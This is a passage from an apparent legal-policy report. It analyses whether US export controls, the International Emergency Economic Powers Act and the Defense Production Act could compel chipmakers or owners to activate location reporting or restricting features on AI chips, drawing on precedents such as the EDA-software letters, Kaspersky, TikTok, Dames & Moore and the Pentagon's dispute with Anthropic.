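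The software-key rule gives BIS little influence, since AI chips generally work without renewable keys. The November rule may give BIS more, because it covers software related to advanced chips as well as the chips. It applies to a particular driver or firmware release only if BIS classifies that release as covered software. The exclusion for published software in BIS's *Part 734* is a bigger obstacle. If anyone can download a driver, it usually doesn't need a licence that BIS could withhold.

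BIS might be able to change that. Part 734 describes how far BIS has used its authority and expressly leaves the limits of that authority undefined. A new rule could require a licence for AI chip firmware, with an exception for versions that include location reporting. BIS could then withdraw the exception from a company that misused it, since it already bars exporters from using an exception after their right to it has been suspended or revoked.

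Export rules for encryption software are a partial precedent. Some encryption software remains controlled even when it is available online, and BIS tells distributors what precautions to build into their download systems. For certain products, the system should check whether any computer outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom has an internet address that suggests it belongs to a foreign government. It should also show users a notice about export controls and require them to acknowledge it. A rule on AI chip firmware would go further by governing what the software does as well as who may receive it.

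Such a rule would weaken security, because a customer who refused location reporting would also miss security fixes. BIS could allow separate security updates, but then customers would have less reason to accept the reporting feature. Controlled downloads would at least hinder smugglers.

### Letters to individual companies

An "is informed" letter binds a company as soon as the company receives it, and BIS does not have to publish a rule first. In May 2025, BIS sent such letters to the makers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips.

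BIS sent Cadence a letter dated 23 May, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. Siemens, the third large supplier, confirmed that BIS had contacted it too. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), one letter required a licence for certain design software and technology whenever a party to the transaction was in China. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts the day its letter arrived (Synopsys, 2025), and all three companies suspended sales and access to technology in China, according to Caixin Global (2025).

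BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July. Synopsys then said it was working to "restore access to the recently restricted products in China", and Cadence made a similar statement (Export Compliance Daily 2025). Customers had evidently lost access to products they already used, as well as the chance to buy new ones. BIS had thus interrupted the use of installed products without ordering anyone to disable them, by requiring a licence for what suppliers had to keep providing.

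The case is less helpful as a precedent for activating a feature on AI chips. Makers of design software, a paid product, can stop serving a customer in China, but a chip keeps working when its maker stops sending updates. A letter cannot require a licence for published drivers that are outside the EAR, but it could cover firmware that a maker supplies privately to large customers, or controlled technical help from its engineers. BIS could then license that support only for customers who had switched on location reporting. In its 2025 letters, BIS told companies to stop supplying something, which takes no engineering, and did not make anyone develop a new function.

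Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban imposed by the letters as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports. BIS lifted it after the two governments reached a trade agreement. Foreign customers might reasonably worry that Washington would use their dependence on chip support in the same way, which would give them another reason to avoid chips that need regular permission from the maker.

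### Contract terms

Chipmakers usually license their firmware instead of selling it. The licence can restrict how the customer uses the firmware, and a separate support agreement can require the customer to run a recent version. A maker could therefore include location reporting in the next release and refuse to support customers who keep the old one.

A maker generally cannot add terms to a completed sale without the customer's agreement or an earlier contract that allows the change. A new term is easiest to introduce when a customer orders more chips, renews support or downloads software under a new licence. If the customer breaks the term, the maker can end support or go to court, but the chip will keep running in the meantime. Makers are also reluctant to sue companies they hope will buy the next generation of chips.

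Contracts are useful to a government because they can bind foreign buyers who might dispute an American agency's authority over them. BIS could make an export licence conditional on the maker putting a location clause in its sales contract. The Malaysian company would then owe the duty to its supplier, which could enforce it like any other contract term.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun to use its commercial position in this way. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for managing large numbers of GPUs. Martin describes a May 2026 blog post in which Nvidia promoted the tool as a free, open-source service that could map a customer's GPUs around the world, monitor their health and use cryptography to check their integrity. Most of these functions are useful to an honest data-centre operator regardless of what BIS wants.

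The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 covers foreign "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Nvidia said the tool "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". By this description, customers produce the evidence and BIS examines it in an audit, rather than the government receiving a continuous feed. Nvidia will also keep inspecting chips at customers' sites.

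The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait, even though moving a chip between them is a reexport.

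Fleet Intelligence works on chips that customers already have, because Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs in the field. It is less clear whether Nvidia will make neoclouds install it on all their existing chips, since the announcement applies the requirement to providers and does not distinguish between old and new chips. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what would happen to a provider that refused. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Losing that status would be a commercial penalty that could affect a company even if it had promised nothing when it bought its chips.

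Nobody publicly ordered Nvidia to do this. It acted 11 days after the new BIS rule took effect, and its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress that week about China's access to its chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval for GPUs. If applicants volunteer the feature, BIS can write their promise into the licence, which turns a private company's requirement into a legal duty without an activation order.

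### Owners with nothing to lose

This pressure works only if the owner wants more chips or software updates. A cloud company that has finished buying chips and whose software is stable can keep its current firmware for years. It will miss security fixes and eventually have trouble running newer programs, but it may prefer that to reporting where its chips are. The pressure is strongest on growing companies that expect to buy every new generation of chips.

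This leverage also misses many buyers who never had a licence. Before November 2026 BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for most sales of AI chips to Malaysia, so many chips there may have no licence conditions. Their owners become easier to influence only if they want more chips, move the old ones or sell computing power to Chinese companies above the threshold. The holders of the 10,000 smuggled chips in the test case have no licence to lose and probably no contract with the maker. Refusing them support may make the chips less useful, but it will not make them report.

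Export licensing barely reaches the 60,000 chips in American data centres. Sending them firmware is not an export, and ordinarily would not be one even if a foreign company owned the data centre, because the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled code. Nvidia could still require Fleet Intelligence in its contracts with American customers, but its announcement covers only neoclouds abroad. BIS might try to make Nvidia's export licences depend on how it treats those American customers, but it would have to explain how chips that stay in Ohio are relevant to a shipment to Malaysia.

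## Emergency economic powers and foreign-owned chips

Licensing gives BIS little leverage over an owner who wants no more chips, updates or permissions. The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977 and which underlies most American economic sanctions, gives the President a power that doesn't depend on anyone applying for a licence. In a declared emergency, the President can "direct and compel" the "use" of property in which a foreigner has an interest. This wording comes closer to describing an activation order than that of any other existing statute.

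### Declaring an emergency

To use IEEPA, the President must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He must then declare a national emergency about it. He can use IEEPA only against that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration.

Chip smuggling would probably qualify, since the buyers are abroad and the government already restricts AI chips on national security grounds. The President might not need a new declaration. An emergency declared in 2001 concerns foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology, and Presidents kept renewing it after ECRA passed in 2018. But the 2001 declaration also cited the expiry of an older export statute, which ECRA has since replaced, so a new declaration would be safer.

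The procedural requirements are light. The President is supposed to consult Congress beforehand where possible, and must report to it immediately and then every six months. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end one sooner only by passing a law, which the President can veto. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, declared during the 1979 Iran hostage crisis.

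### What "direct and compel" could mean

IEEPA authorizes the president to investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit certain dealings in property. These dealings include acquiring, holding, using, transferring and exporting the property, as well as "exercising any right, power, or privilege with respect to" it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven dealings in the statute, which combine into 99 possible actions.

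Two of these combinations suit an activation order. "Compel" and "use" fit an order to the chip's owner, because running chips with location reporting switched on is a way of using them. "Compel" and "exercising any ... power" fit an order to the maker, because only the maker can sign firmware that the chip will accept, and that ability is a power with respect to the chip in the ordinary sense of the word. ECRA's phrase "measures for compliance" is much vaguer about who has to do what.

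The power also extends abroad, because it requires only that either the person or the property be subject to US jurisdiction. An American chipmaker is under US jurisdiction wherever its chips are, so the President could issue the company an order about chips in Malaysia, provided a foreigner has an interest in them.

The government also has a stronger basis for ordering the activation of restricting features under IEEPA than under ECRA, which mostly does not regulate the use of a lawfully held chip. IEEPA lets the President "prevent or prohibit" the use of foreign-owned property, and a feature that blocks a chip prevents its use.

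The chipmaker can make a good argument in reply that telling someone to use property in a certain way presupposes that the property can already be used that way. These chips can't report their location until the chipmaker finishes the firmware. It would write that firmware with its own staff and sign it with its own key, and no foreigner has an interest in either. On this view, the President could perhaps compel an owner to switch on a finished feature, but could not compel the chipmaker to do engineering work in California merely because the resulting firmware would later run on a foreigner's chip.

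An owner could also challenge a permanent kill switch as confiscation, which Congress dealt with separately and allowed only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has come under attack. The owner would still have legal title to the chips, but could reasonably argue that the government had taken all their value. A temporary block that ended once the owner proved where the chips were would look more like an ordinary freeze.

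### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under his power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote for the majority, also relied on the major questions doctrine, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. Under that doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic importance. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary rules for reading statutes were enough.

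The ruling helps the case for activation orders in one respect. The government had argued that "regulate" lies between "compel" and "prohibit", and so must include tariffs, which are milder than either. The majority answered that tariffs fall outside this range because they raise revenue. Location reporting raises no revenue, so the majority's objection to tariffs doesn't apply to it. The majority also objected that the main dissent's broad reading of "regulate" would make the other eight verbs, which include "direct" and "compel", "wasted ink". This implies that "direct" and "compel" each have a meaning of their own.

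But the justices described the verbs in terms of sanctions and trade. The majority said each authorises an action for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A chipmaker that sells abroad is a domestic actor in foreign commerce, but the majority's examples were a block on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a ban on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Kagan wrote that the other 98 combinations all allow penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, relying on committee reports from 1941 and 1977, thought Congress meant the President to freeze and control foreign property. Developing firmware does not fit naturally into any of these descriptions.

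The lack of precedent may matter more. No President before Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs, and the majority treated this as strong evidence that the power did not exist. Presidents have mostly used the Act to block property and forbid dealings, and seldom, if ever, to make a company re-engineer a product. A court could draw the same inference against the first activation order, though the inference should be weaker because IEEPA mentions compulsion but not tariffs.

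Kagan also objected that the government's reading would let Presidents escape the limits that Congress had written into other tariff laws, such as a 15% cap or a 150-day limit. Chipmakers could similarly argue that an IEEPA order would evade ECRA, but their argument would be weaker because ECRA has no detailed rules on activating features.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought it made no sense that a President could ban all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. The same reasoning would favour a conditional order. If the President may forbid an American company from servicing foreign-owned chips, he can presumably allow the service on condition that the chips report their location. The majority rejected Kavanaugh's argument because of the special status of taxes, and it declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports.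 A conditional ban is therefore more likely to be upheld than a direct order to write software.

The tariff litigation also shows that a legally doubtful order can stay in effect while it is challenged in court. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the lower courts paused their decisions against the tariffs, which remained in effect until the Supreme Court ruled. A chipmaker might also have to comply with an activation order while it sued. By the time it won, the new firmware would already be running on its customers' chips, and the government could not reverse that with a refund, as it could with a tariff.

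### Iranian assets

The leading case on "compel" arose from the Iran hostage crisis. In November 1979 President Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, said that Iran owed it about $3.4 million for site studies for a planned nuclear power plant. The company obtained court orders attaching Iranian assets so that they could be used to pay it if it won. In January 1981 the United States agreed to transfer Iran's assets as part of the deal that freed the hostages. Carter then cancelled the attachments and ordered the banks holding Iranian money to send it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

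In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the company argued that IEEPA let the President only continue a freeze or lift it. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to read the statute as if the words "transfer", "compel" and "nullify" had no meaning, and upheld both the cancellation of the attachments and the orders to the banks. The President can therefore use IEEPA to require private American companies to take action with foreign property, as well as to stop them from acting.

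The banks could easily do what Carter asked, however, because they already held the money and transferring money is their ordinary business. The property also belonged to a hostile government, and the Court stressed that frozen assets serve as a "bargaining chip" in negotiations with such a government. A Malaysian cloud company that bought its chips lawfully is in a very different position from Iran in 1979.

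Another part of the decision helps chipmakers. The President had also suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran, and the Court held that IEEPA did not authorise this, because a lawsuit to establish a debt was not a transaction in Iranian property, even though the winner might later collect from such property. The Court upheld the suspension on other grounds, mainly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. By the same logic, writing code is not a dealing in a Malaysian company's chips just because the code may later run on them, though signing an update and sending it to those particular chips comes much closer to being one.

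The precedent offers limited support to either side. The Court said in 1981 that it was deciding as little as possible, and the majority in *Learning Resources* called that earlier case "exceedingly narrow".

### When IEEPA kept export controls alive

IEEPA has already supported an entire export control system. ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired several times, and for almost all of the period from 1994 to 2018, Presidents kept the EAR in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA. Exporters still had to obtain licences, obey their conditions and keep records. The rules on reexports still applied to foreign companies holding American goods.

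This history strengthens the government's claim that IEEPA covers more than bank accounts. It also suggests that "property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" can include an American-made machine in Malaysia. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain how IEEPA had supported controls on the machine's reexport by a Malaysian owner. A government lawyer could cite this history to argue that the President may direct the Malaysian company itself, as well as the American maker.

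But IEEPA sustained familiar controls on the movement of goods and technology, which did not require sellers to add functions to products their customers already owned. Those years therefore support using IEEPA as a substitute for ECRA's licensing powers, but offer much weaker support for an order that goes beyond what ECRA allows.

### Demanding records of where chips are

The legal basis for collecting information under IEEPA is stronger. The President may require any person to report under oath on property in which a foreigner "has or has had any interest". He may also demand contracts, letters and other papers in that person's possession. Like clause (8) of ECRA, this power would cover any location records that the chip's maker or a cloud company already has.

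The President may also order people to "keep a full record" of dealings in such property. A maker could hardly keep a full record of where its foreign-owned chips are without location reporting, so a record-keeping order might in practice amount to an activation order. A court might well resist that use, because a duty to record what a company knows or does is different from a duty to build a system to find out what its customers are doing.

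### Personal messages and information

The President cannot use IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" four kinds of activity. Two of them, humanitarian donations and travel, hardly matter for AI chips. The other two are personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and the import or export of information and informational materials, such as films and news feeds. Congress added the protection for informational materials in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries.

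Courts relied on these exceptions to block the first attempt to ban TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the app, and the Commerce Department then prohibited five kinds of business dealing with it, including distributing the app or its updates through app stores and hosting its data. The government described these prohibitions as rules about commercial transactions between companies, but two federal judges found that they probably regulated protected communication and information indirectly, and issued preliminary injunctions.

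The judges used different tests. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania looked at the restrictions' effect, which would have been to stop more than 100 million Americans from sharing material on the app. She found that the restrictions would intrude on an area that Congress had shielded from sanctions (Jeydel and Egan, 2021, *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*). In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia looked at the government's goals. He held that a rule indirectly regulates information when controlling information is one of its goals, and that a mere side effect is not enough. The government's own documents listed two goals, keeping Americans' data from flowing to China and stopping Chinese propaganda, and both concerned what people shared on the app.

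A location order aimed at smuggling would probably pass Nichols's test, because its goal would be to find chips. An order to activate a restricting feature would need more care. Suppose the government ordered a maker to disable a foreign data centre that ran a popular chatbot or messaging service. Under Beetlestone's test, the order might be unlawful because millions of users would lose the service. Under Nichols's test, the result would depend on the government's purpose. An official memo complaining about the chatbot's political answers could invalidate an otherwise sound order, since Nichols read the whole decision record and did not accept the narrower purpose that government lawyers offered in court.

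A signed location report sent from a chip in Kuala Lumpur to a landmark server in Virginia literally brings information into the United States, and Congress barred the President from using emergency economic powers to regulate or prohibit information. The government could answer that Congress left "direct and compel" out of the exceptions, but that argument is rather technical, because a rule that makes a chip send messages does regulate them in the ordinary sense. The government would do better to argue that Congress was protecting books, films and news, and had no reason to protect a smuggler's location data. Neither TikTok case settled this question.

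Nichols reviewed the prohibitions under the Administrative Procedure Act. ECRA largely bars such review, so relying on IEEPA would give an administration stronger statutory language but make it easier for companies to sue the agency carrying out the order.

### Protection for companies that comply

A maker that pushes new firmware onto customers' chips could face lawsuits, because the update might interrupt an expensive training run or breach the sales contract. If the maker is obeying a direction issued under IEEPA, its obligations are discharged to the extent that it complies. The Act also bars courts from holding anyone liable for what they do in good faith in reliance on it.

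This protection could make a formal order more attractive to a chipmaker than informal pressure from BIS. Together with the risk of penalties for refusing, it also gives the maker less reason to test whether the order is lawful. Those penalties closely resemble ECRA's, with a fixed civil amount of $250,000 before inflation adjustments. But the protection has no obvious force outside the United States. A Malaysian judge hearing a Malaysian customer's claim would have no duty to apply an American statute.

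### The supply-chain rules and Kaspersky

The Commerce Department already runs a programme under IEEPA that covers installed technology. In May 2019 Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over the use in the United States of information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries". The emergency was renewed every year up to 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The department's rules, now in 15 CFR part 791, let it review the purchase, installation or use of such technology. According to its *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services*, it can prohibit a transaction or approve it on condition that the parties reduce the risk.

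Commerce's first prohibition under the programme, in June 2024, covered antivirus software from Kaspersky, a company based in Moscow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Final Determination* (2024) reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help Russian intelligence services. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer, so Russia could use it to steal files or put malicious code in an update. Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing, but BIS judged this inadequate because employees in Russia would still have access to the systems.

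The order barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with Americans from 20 July 2024. According to Holland & Knight (2024), from 29 September it also barred the company from supplying updates, including those to the list of threats the software recognises. Nixon Peabody's *BIS’s OICTS issues first Final Determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software* (2024) confirms that the ban covered updates to software already in use. Americans could keep the software without penalty, but it would become steadily less useful.

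The Kaspersky decision is a precedent for using IEEPA to control what a supplier sends to products that customers already have. It offers no example of compulsion, because BIS stopped the company from sending updates but did not make it write one. The process was also slow for an emergency power. The Justice Department referred the matter to Commerce in August 2021, and the final decision came almost three years later.

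The rules are a poor fit for American AI chips. They cover technology designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by people under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. Nvidia is an American company, and Taiwan, where most of its AI chips are made, is not on the list of adversaries. The emergency also concerns technology used in the United States, and smuggled American chips are used abroad.

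Emergency economic powers could still cover some American chips in foreign hands. The Department of Commerce's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* treats technology as supplied by an adversary's company if that company "operates, manages, maintains, repairs, updates, or services" it. If a Chinese-controlled firm ran a data centre in Texas full of Nvidia chips, Commerce could review the arrangement and perhaps allow it only if the chips reported their location. This would affect a few data centres at most.

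### Applying IEEPA to the test case

The 30,000 chips in Malaysia clearly meet the foreign-interest requirement because a Malaysian company owns them. An order for the maker to sign and send finished firmware would have respectable support in the words "compel" and "power". An order to write the firmware would have much weaker support. The President could also direct the Malaysian company to install the firmware, although the company might dispute that its chips are subject to US jurisdiction.

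The President would do better to start by forbidding Americans to service or supply foreign data centres whose AI chips do not report their location, and licensing dealings with data centres whose chips do. Presidents have long used IEEPA in this way, and the threat would cover cloud contracts, repairs and financing as well as future chip shipments. It would not work against a company that needs nothing from Americans. The President could freeze such a company's assets in the United States, but that would be an extreme response to a lawful customer in a friendly country.

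Foreigners also hold the 10,000 smuggled chips in China. IEEPA's text supports a presidential order to disable them better than ECRA's does, and few American judges would have much sympathy for the holders. The practical obstacle is still that smugglers can decline to install whatever the maker sends.

That leaves the 60,000 chips that US firms own and run in the United States. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and these chips ordinarily have none. An emergency over Chinese smuggling could meet the separate requirement of a foreign threat, but it would not create a foreign interest in an Ohio company's chips.

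The government could look for a foreign interest in particular chips. Some might be collateral for a foreign bank's loan, and foreign customers might rent time on others. In the Kaspersky case, BIS relied partly on a Russian company's intellectual property in the software, so it might argue that a foreign firm's rights in a chip component also count as a foreign interest. But Kaspersky's whole product was foreign. If a licensed component could make a chip foreign property, most American phones and cars would be foreign property too, and the limit Congress wrote into IEEPA would exclude almost nothing.

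The power to demand information might cover more of these chips, because it extends to property in which a foreigner "has had" an interest, and a Taiwanese manufacturer may well have owned many of them before delivery. But a demand for existing location records would produce little from these 60,000 chips, since their location reporting has never been switched on.

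## The Defense Production Act and chips inside the United States

Export law gives the government little authority over a chip that stays in the United States, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property. The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 soon after the Korean War began, has neither limit. It lets the President direct private industry for national defence, including companies that sell only to other Americans.

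Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the government require companies to accept its contracts and perform them before other work. Title III lets it offer loans, purchases and subsidies to firms that expand production. Title VII contains the definitions, the power to demand information, the protection from lawsuits and the expiry date. Congress designed these titles to get goods made and delivered, so the government would have to present an activation order as a purchase or a form of rationing.

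### Which powers are in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed after 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it and extended it twice, each time for less than a year.

| Law | Enacted | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37, a funding law | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

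Title I of the DPA expires on 11 December unless a new law extends it again. The latest extension is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) that replaces one date with another. Two bills that could include another extension appeared on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would fund most agencies until 19 March 2027, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the yearly defence bill. Congress used one funding bill and one yearly defence bill to extend the DPA in late 2025.

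Parts of the Defense Production Act would survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that never expire, including section 707, which protects companies that obey an order. Existing contracts also continue. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* said they could arguably still place new orders under framework contracts that already had a priority rating. If the Pentagon had such a contract with a chipmaker, it might be able to order firmware work under it even after Title I expired.

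### How a priority order works

Section 101 lets the President require companies to put defence contracts ahead of their other work. To secure that priority, he can also require "any person he finds to be capable" to accept such contracts. BIS, which also enforces export controls, runs the main system for priority orders, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and writes its rules (15 CFR part 700).

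Other departments run their own versions for food, energy, health and transport. A 2012 executive order divides the work among them, and President Trump amended that division in March 2026, according to Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026). The system is in active use, and in early December the Interior Department issued its own priority rules for energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

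Priority orders, known as rated orders, carry a rating of "DO" or "DX". DO orders take precedence over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders, which are for the most urgent programmes, take precedence over both. A valid order needs the rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the rules. The supplier generally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. If it accepts, it must put the same rating on whatever it buys from its own suppliers to fill the order.

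Every rated order must also serve an approved national defence programme. This requirement has become easier to meet because Congress has repeatedly broadened the DPA's definition of national defence, as Levin (2025) told a House committee. The definition now covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. Knowing which data centres hold the country's AI chips could plausibly serve any of these. Enforcing export controls by catching smugglers fits less naturally, because the DPA is meant to secure supplies for the United States rather than deny them to others.

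Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime, but the penalties are modest, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. ECRA's maximum fine is a hundred times higher. The bigger risk for a chipmaker is that the government can ask a federal court for an injunction. If the court grants it, continued refusal would be contempt.

### "Not supplied" and "not capable of being performed"

The rules let a supplier reject a rated order for several reasons, including when the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment, or when the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not capable of being performed".

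That phrase tests an order for an item by what the company sells, and an order for a service by what the company can do. A chipmaker that has never sold location firmware could reject an order for it as an item. But if the government ordered the engineering work as a service, the chipmaker would have to say that it could not do the work to reject the order. That claim would be hard to defend for Nvidia after releasing Fleet Intelligence, and for any chipmaker whose engineers had built a prototype.

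Government lawyers would therefore write the order as a purchase of services, and the DPA's definitions would help them. The Act defines "services" to include any effort needed for or incidental to the development or use of a critical technology item. It defines "materials" to include "technical information or services ancillary to the use of" a product, which fits firmware support fairly well.

A chipmaker may also reject an order for something it provides only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. It could argue that this covers firmware work, because it writes firmware for its own products and rarely sells that work separately. But it supplies the firmware to every customer, so a court might well find that the work is not for the chipmaker's own use.

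These grounds protect a company less than they appear to, because they come from BIS's rules and not from the statute. BIS could amend the rules or issue a directive that overrides them for one company. All that Section 101 itself requires of the company is that it be capable. But the section also requires a contract or order, so somebody has to be buying something, and BIS cannot remove that requirement.

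General Motors is the best-known example of a company being pushed into a new line of work. In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, President Trump directed the health department to use the DPA to make GM accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never produced. The department then signed a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators for about $489 million. GM was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist firm, Ventec, and did not contest the order, so no court decided whether it could have refused. The government bought and took delivery of new machines, and the order did not affect anything GM had already sold.

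### Buying a change to somebody else's chips

An activation order would not give the government the usual delivery. If the Defense Department ordered "development, signing and publication of firmware that enables location reporting, by 1 July", the maker could do all three. But the department would receive very little for its money, because the benefit would be changes to 60,000 chips owned by other companies.

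Section 101 does not require the government to keep what it buys, and the government orders ammunition for allies and vaccines for the public. On this view, it can also pay for firmware and let the maker give it away. The argument seems sound for writing, signing and publishing the code, all of which the maker does with its own staff and property.

An order to the maker could not cover installation, because the maker cannot restart a customer's servers and so is not capable of performing that service. The government would have to place a separate order with each owner, perhaps for a monthly supply of signed location reports. Data-centre companies sell computing, and few if any sell such reports. They could supply them once the firmware existed, but the contract would be a purchase in form only, since its purpose would be to make the owner submit to monitoring.

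The DPA's history supports chip owners. Title II of the 1950 Act let the government requisition private property. Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the powers to control wages, prices and consumer credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Owners could argue that a forced change to their chips is a small requisition and that Congress took this power away. They would also cite the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

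Section 303 lets the President provide for the modification of privately owned industrial facilities, but it belongs to Title III, under which the government pays and the company agrees. A court might infer that if Congress had wanted Title I to compel such changes, it would have said so.

The government could still use Title III to pay for the firmware if the maker were willing. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under current law, section 303 projects need a separate act of Congress only when they exceed $50 million. By Avellar and Grunewald's estimates, the firmware and several years of running the landmark servers would cost less than that. The President would have to determine that the technology was essential to national defence and that industry would not provide it in time without help. Fleet Intelligence would make the second finding harder to justify for Nvidia, though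 not necessarily for its smaller competitors.

Title I works much better when the government is a real customer. The Defense Department buys a lot of cloud computing, and its procurement rules already generally require cloud companies to keep its data in the United States. It could place a rated order for computing on chips whose location can be verified. If the cloud company accepted, it would have to pass the rating on to the chipmaker when it ordered the firmware. Everyone in this chain would be supplying something the government uses, and the cloud company, which owns the chips, would install the firmware to fulfil its own contract.

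This would cover only chips that do government work, perhaps a few thousand of the 60,000. But it would remove the largest obstacle to every other kind of order, because the maker would have finished and signed the firmware. The next day, BIS could ask foreign customers to install it as a licence condition.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to change the terms on which the AI company Anthropic supplied its Claude models. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and its terms did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and argued that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military may do.

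Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he could end the contract, declare the company a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its model, Claude, on the government's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and another as essential.

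When the deadline passed, the government did not use the DPA. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which he formally did in early March. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while a separate challenge proceeded. Those cases concern procurement law and retaliation, so they do not settle what the DPA allows.

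The threat led lawyers to work out what a DPA order to an AI company could demand. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* that the answer depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, it could say it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold and disputing only the terms. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, the company could reply that it did not make such a product.

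Even the milder demand is open to challenge, because a supplier may hold a customer who places a rated order to the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the rule is meant for matters such as price and payment, and that otherwise a supplier could escape any rated order by writing the right clause into its standard contract. Both readings are reasonable, and almost no case law addresses the point. An order to retrain would also have raised the question of whether compelled code is compelled speech.

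The same distinction applies to an activation order. Ordering Nvidia to supply Fleet Intelligence, which it already distributes, resembles demanding the existing model on new terms. Ordering another maker to write location firmware from scratch resembles demanding a retrained one. A feature that restricts the chip is even further from anything the makers supply. The case for the chip order is weaker in one respect than the case for either version of the Anthropic demand, because the Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and wanted to use Claude itself, whereas the chips would mostly be running other people's work.

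### Rationing chips on conditions

Section 101 also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence, and this power does not depend on a purchase. Under BIS's rules, an allocation order can limit how much of something a company may use, require it to reserve capacity, or direct it to take or refrain from a particular action. Such a directive can prohibit the use of selected materials.

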